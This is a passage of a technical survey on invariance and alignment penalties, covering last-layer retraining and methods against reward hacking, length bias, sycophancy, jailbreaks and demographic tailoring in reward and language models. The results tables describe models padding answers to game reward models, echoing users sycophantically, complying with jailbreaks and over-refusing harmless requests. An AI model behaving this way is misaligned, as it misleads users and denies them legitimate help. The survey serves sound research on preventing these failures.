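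Starting from rich features does not change what the penalty favours. In the two-feature model, the classification loss and the pairwise penalty have a single joint minimum, so training long enough leads to the same weights from any starting point. A deep network has many solutions, and training usually stops well before convergence, so the starting point can matter. But if λ is large enough to collapse each class to a point, the extra features will still disappear. These methods are best suited to cases where the encoder learns too few features, and they need a moderate λ to keep the features they add.

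### Retraining only the last layer

Sometimes the encoder already has the features it needs. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network by ERM, freeze its encoder and fit a new last layer on data with balanced groups. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of this method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), was only 0.2 points below that of Yadav and colleagues' method, which needs generated backgrounds and contrastive alignment.

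The two-feature model shows why this works. If half the retraining examples have a cue strength of 1 and half have −1, the average strength $\bar a$ is zero. Minimising squared error then sets $w_s$ to zero and keeps the stable feature in use, which gives 84% accuracy under reversal. Pairwise alignment reached at most 71% in the same model.

Alignment is unnecessary when a new head on the frozen ERM encoder performs well on every group and the user has enough balanced data to train it. The data should be new to the encoder, which may have memorised the rare combinations of cue and label in its training set. It should also include examples in which the cue and the label disagree. If every waterbird in it is on water, the new head can learn to use the background just as the old one did. Alignment can still help when the encoder contains too little information about the stable feature, or when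 nobody can label the groups.

Retraining the last layer cannot repair an encoder that has already collapsed, so it is sensible to try this retraining on the ERM network before adding an alignment penalty.

### Requirements and evidence on collapse

| Remedy | Information required | Evidence that collapse itself improved |
|---|---|---|
| CIA-LRA | Graph links and neighbours' class labels | Higher within-class variance than CIA on synthetic data at the same λ, but with a weaker total penalty |
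| MESSI | Environment and class labels | Higher effective rank than other expert models; no such comparison with global alignment |
| Class-conditional loss and autoencoder | Class labels and augmentations | Better finer-label probes and tighter clusters of finer classes, without cross-environment alignment |
| DivIL | Augmentations and whatever the chosen penalty needs | Longer embeddings of stable features with IRM and V-REx, which may reflect scale alone |
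| Logit attribution matching | Pairs that show the same object | Accuracy gains only |
| Domain-connecting contrastive learning | Environment and class labels and a pretrained network | Accuracy gains only |
| Richer starting features | Class labels and extra training rounds | Aimed at missing features, not at collapse under same-class alignment |
| Last-layer retraining | Balanced data, usually with group labels | None needed, because the encoder does not change |

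## Alignment penalties in reward models and language models

Researchers have also applied alignment penalties to language models, where the examples are texts and nobody supplies a fixed list of classes. Many of these methods act on a reward model, a network that scores responses to a prompt and learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that score highly. If people more often chose the longer response, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model then learns to pad its answers.

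In a reward model, responses of equal quality take the place of a class, and ranges of length or kinds of style take the place of environments. In a language model that writes the answers, prompts with the same intent take the place of a class, and the environments are different wordings. Neither quality nor intent usually comes with a label. For a prompt *x*, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the usual loss is

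$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where *r* is the score and σ the logistic function. The loss compares responses to the same prompt only, so a preferred response to one prompt may be worse than a rejected response to another.

### Equal scores at every length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want a score that would stay the same if only the spurious factor changed. A direct test would need, for example, a 50-word version of a 100-word response with the same quality, which is hard to write. They therefore use a weaker condition, that the distribution of scores should be the same at every length. Their causal reward model sorts responses into *M* bins by length and penalises differences between the bins with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

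$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in F}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big)^2.$$

MMD finds the function whose average differs most between the two distributions and squares that difference. A kernel determines the set *F* of allowed functions, and with a Gaussian kernel MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. With $P_m$ for the distribution of scores in bin *m*, the training objective is

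$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

Scores within a bin can vary freely as long as every bin has the same distribution, so this penalty does not cause the collapse that pairwise distances do.

The unconditional form ignores which responses people preferred, so it is a kind of marginal matching. A conditional form separates preferred responses from rejected ones and matches the bins within each set. This is closer to same-class alignment, although "preferred" is only a rough substitute for a level of quality.

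An invented example shows how much ranking accuracy each form loses if longer responses really are better. Each response has a content score and a length, independent and Gaussian with equal variance, and people choose the response with the higher sum. Length either adds as much to true quality as content does, or adds nothing and people are biased towards it. The table gives the share of pairs that a linear reward model ranks correctly by true quality. In the conditional form, the penalty is assumed to remove the correlation between the model's score and length within each set.

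| Reward model | Length adds real quality | People are biased towards length |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 75% |
| Unconditional | 75% | 100% |
| Conditional | 81% | 94% |

The preference data are the same in both columns, so more data of this kind cannot show which column applies. The conditional form still gives length about a fifth as much weight as content. Among preferred responses, shorter ones tend to have better content, and the penalty offsets this by slightly rewarding length.

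The choice of penalty therefore depends on what one judges to be spurious. Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "true" causality here means what the user believes to be true. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Veitch and colleagues that the right penalty also depends on whether the text causes the label or the reverse.

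### Results on sycophancy, length and other biases

To test for sycophancy, Wang, Zhao and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They then trained the language model Llama-3 8B against each reward model and sampled 50 responses per test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

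These figures may exaggerate the improvement. If each response independently contained the phrase 97% of the time, all 50 responses would contain it for only 22% of prompts. The paper also describes the measure inconsistently, so the actual rate is uncertain. The user in the prompt template suggests the correct answer, so the test measures a verbal habit more than agreement with false beliefs.

In another experiment, the language model had to classify reviews as positive or negative, and every positive example mentioned one concept, such as food. Each cell below gives accuracy when the concept is present, then the size of the bias towards or away from a positive answer, where zero is best. Both are averaged over three concepts.

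| Reward model | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70.1 / 13.9 | 73.9 / 18.2 | 67.0 / 9.9 |
| Unconditional | 97.7 / 3.8 | 88.0 / 11.7 | 65.3 / 2.3 |
| Conditional | 98.6 / 0.6 | 57.6 / 6.2 | 82.4 / 1.8 |

On IMDB, the conditional form had the least bias but lowered accuracy by 16 points, to 57.6%. Low bias means little at that accuracy, because a model that guesses at random has no bias either. The unconditional form avoided this loss on IMDB but did not improve accuracy on the Amazon reviews, so neither form is reliably better.

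For length, both forms won more comparisons than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Larger values of λ also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. The experiment does not separate questions that need a long answer from those that do not, so this shift toward shorter responses could be either a correction of the length bias or an overcorrection.

In a test of discrimination by race, gender and age, the average effect of these attributes on decisions fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. In the same experiment, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to 1,000 ordinary queries to measure general response quality. They report little change, but the comparison did not test knowledge or reasoning.

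Both forms require someone to name the spurious factor in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this by splitting the embedding into a causal part, which determines the reward, and a non-causal part. An adversary removes information about the reward from the non-causal part. But a spurious cue that predicts people's choices also contains information about the reward, so the adversary pushes it towards the causal part. Only a separate limit on how much information the causal part holds counters this.

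The new method nevertheless performed well. When the training data linked a sycophantic prefix to the preferred responses, accuracy on familiar dialogue data fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for the new one. The new method did not appear to harm general ability, at least in mathematics. Language models trained against the new reward model correctly answered 74.0% of familiar problems and 89.6% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for those trained against the ordinary reward model.

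### Transferring preferences with DIAL

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, address the case where people have compared responses in a source domain, such as English, but not in a target domain, such as Korean. Their method, DIAL, trains a reward model on the source preferences while matching the embeddings of source and target responses.

DIAL measures the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one set of embeddings would have to move to coincide with the other. A critic head *d* estimates it by finding a function, with a limit on its steepness, whose average differs as much as possible between the domains. The encoder then reduces that difference:

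$$\min_{\text{encoder}}\ \max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d].$$

This is again marginal matching, much like domain-adversarial training. Unequal class proportions may matter less here because each preference pair contains one preferred and one rejected response. If the target responses also come in such pairs, the proportions are equal in both domains.

The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on source preferences and one trained on target preferences, all based on the small language model Gemma-2b. The first three rows give accuracy in the target domain, and the last gives rank correlation with human scores.

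| Source and target | Source preferences only | DIAL | Target preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal to informal posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

To test a spurious reward directly, Wu and Choudhury gave the model sets of five foods, four from one category and one from another, and asked for the odd one out. If the main category in training is always fruit, the rule "not fruit" works as well as the intended rule, but it does not single out the right item in sets made mostly of vegetables. In new categories, the model trained on source preferences alone often scored about 20%, no better than guessing, while DIAL did much better without target labels. Matching probably helps because the share of fruit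 differs between the domains, so an embedding that encodes fruit incurs a penalty.

Wu and Choudhury also describe a case where this fails. Suppose the source sets contain fruit with one odd vegetable, and the target sets contain vegetables with one odd fruit. If each set supplies one right and one wrong answer, half the answers are fruit in both domains. The embeddings can therefore match perfectly across domains even though the rule "not fruit" picks the wrong answer in every target pair. Comparing only the right answers across domains would expose the error, but that requires target labels.

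Their theoretical bound does not rule this out for learned embeddings. It limits the target error to the source error plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, but has no equivalent of β, the term for disagreement between the domains in Ganin and colleagues' bound. If the distance is between the original texts, as the theorem states, training cannot reduce it. The main results cover only target-domain and target-task performance, so they do not show whether DIAL lowers source accuracy or general ability.

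### Matching outputs and matching activations

Counterfactual pairs are hard to obtain for response length, but researchers can often create them when working with a language model. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) wrap a clean prompt in irrelevant text. The wrapper might state the user's preference for a wrong answer, or it might be a jailbreak, which is wording designed to make the model comply with a harmful request. They compare two ways of making the model ignore the wrapper.

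Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, matches outputs. The initial model writes a response *y* to the clean prompt, and training raises the probability of the same response to the wrapped prompt by minimising

$$-\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid p_{\text{wrapped}}).$$

Averaged over responses, this is a KL divergence with a fixed target, plus a constant. Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the network's internal vectors *h* instead:

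$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\text{init},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2.$$

The average runs over layers *l* and over the tokens *t* that both versions of the prompt share at the end. In early experiments, matching all token positions made the model's behaviour diverge. Both methods use a fixed target from the initial model, so mapping every prompt to one point does not minimise the loss.

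Irpan and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They measured sycophancy with the same questions, adding a wrong answer suggested by the user. BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally. BCT did not lower MMLU accuracy, and it raised accuracy by about two standard errors on two models with 27 billion parameters.

The methods differed more on jailbreaks. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

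| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT blocked far more attacks but made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Part of this increase in refusals came from the rule for choosing settings, since some milder BCT runs stayed more helpful. The test measured only refusals, not answer quality.

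BCT and ACT appear to work differently. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the activations for clean and wrapped prompts, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss.

The quality of the fixed target is limited by the initial model. Irpan and colleagues kept only the jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean request, because otherwise training could make the model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment.

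### Anchoring on the reliable case

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, take the target from a prompt whose answer a simple rule can check, such as a multiple-choice question. Open-ended prompts with the same intent, including jailbreaks, need a less reliable judge. The researchers argue that a symmetric penalty can close the gap between the two kinds of prompt by making performance worse on the one that a rule can check.

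Let $R_a$ be the risk, or negative average reward, on the reliable prompts and $R_o$ the risk on the open-ended ones. With V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks, the objective for two cases is

$$\tfrac12(R_a+R_o)+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a-R_o)^2,\qquad\text{with slope}\quad \tfrac12\big[1-\lambda(R_o-R_a)\big]\ \text{in } R_a.$$

If $R_o$ is higher, the penalty alone always favours a higher $R_a$. The full objective does so only when λ times the gap exceeds 1. With a gap of 0.4, for example, λ would have to exceed 2.5.

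Their method, anchor invariance regularisation (AIR), uses the reliable risk as a fixed target and sums over the open-ended prompts *c*:

$$\Omega_{\text{AIR}}=\sum_{c\neq a}\big(R_c-\mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2.$$

The stop-gradient sg keeps the penalty from acting directly on $R_a$, although changes to shared weights can still affect $R_a$. AIR also lowers the reward on an open-ended prompt when it exceeds the reliable reward, on the assumption that the judge has been fooled. This requires the two rewards to be on comparable scales, and it penalises open-ended answers that really are better.

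Wang, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Each cell gives accuracy over all prompts, then the share of intents for which the model handled every version correctly. The prompts in the unfamiliar tests were generated by different models and procedures.

| Test | GRPO | With V-REx | With AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
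| Safety, familiar | 96.9 / 71.2 | 82.2 / 35.4 | 98.5 / 84.6 |
| Moral reasoning, familiar | 75.4 / 34.3 | 58.2 / 7.2 | 85.5 / 59.9 |
| Mathematics, familiar | 93.8 / 64.6 | 93.0 / 60.7 | 93.6 / 63.7 |
| Safety, unfamiliar | 73.0 / 13.7 | 62.3 / 8.8 | 88.2 / 60.8 |
| Moral reasoning, unfamiliar | 62.7 / 14.7 | 53.1 / 3.7 | 80.7 / 47.8 |
| Mathematics, unfamiliar | 82.3 / 40.7 | 83.2 / 42.5 | 88.5 / 61.1 |

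On average, AIR raised the share of intents handled consistently by 12.7 points on familiar tests and 33.5 on unfamiliar ones. V-REx reduced accuracy most in safety and moral reasoning, where the judge matters most. This fits the explanation, but the accuracies combine reliable and open-ended prompts, so they do not show directly that V-REx lowered accuracy on the reliable ones.

Mathematics is the only general capability measured in the main results. With GRPO, AIR left accuracy nearly unchanged on familiar problems and improved it on unfamiliar ones. With GSPO, another reinforcement-learning method, accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell from 87.6% to 86.3%. The safety prompts are all harmful requests, so they cannot be used to measure whether AIR also makes the model refuse harmless requests more often, as BCT did.

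AIR also reduced the average distance between the embeddings of different versions of an intent and their common centre, from 86.5 to 71.5. Wang, Yao and colleagues interpret this as invariance, but shrinking all the embeddings could have the same effect.

### Pairs with no reliable side

When two prompts differ only in the user's race or gender, neither is a natural anchor. Demir and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on such pairs with GRPO and a reward model that reacts to mentions of race and gender. The reward model scored identical responses about 0.24 higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. It also scored responses slightly higher under the prompt they were written for. GRPO cancels the constant difference but not this second effect, so it teaches the model to tailor its answers to the user's race or gender.

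They compared four remedies. Response Matching penalises the JS divergence between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts. Reward Symmetrization scores each response under both prompts, after swapping words such as "he" and "she", and averages the scores. This allows a response with scores of 10 and 2 to beat one with 5 and 5. Reward Expectation Matching compares the average rewards μ and μ′ of the responses to the two prompts:

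$$\tfrac12(\mu-\mu')^2.$$

Like the penalty on class means in the two-feature model, this allows responses to the same prompt to differ. But if the reward model adds 0.24 to every score under one prompt, the penalty is positive even when the answers are equally good. The fourth method, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, removes this constant by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. With τ for the word swap, it minimises

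$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

The penalty is symmetric, so it can lower the better set of answers as well as raise the worse one. The main GRPO reward works against lowering the better set.

Three language models judged whether the answers kept the same substance, tone and assumptions about the user's abilities, and whether they added unrequested comments about the group. Plain GRPO scored lowest on every criterion and the transformed method scored highest overall, although agreement between the judges was only fair. No method restored the invariance the model had before reinforcement learning.

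Response Matching did well on multiple-choice tests but worse on longer answers. In one pair of answers about saving money, the average divergence per token was only 0.005, yet the one to a Black user recommended Black-led financial institutions and the one to a white user did not. Small differences at each token can lead to different text over a long response.

On prompts that did not mention a group, all the methods ended with about the same reward as plain GRPO. General response quality did not appear to fall, but the reward model that scored these responses was also used in training, so this measure could miss other losses. When Demir and colleagues raised the weight of the transformed penalty from 0.1 to 0.2, both the reward and the judges' scores fell.

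Race or gender sometimes matters to the answer, as in a request for notable female filmmakers. Demir and colleagues therefore labelled the pairs where it matters and, in a separate experiment, applied the penalty only to the other pairs. The judged quality of answers that should use race or gender stayed close to its initial level. But the transformed method was less accurate than plain GRPO on multiple-choice questions that require treating groups differently, even though it never penalized pairs of that kind.
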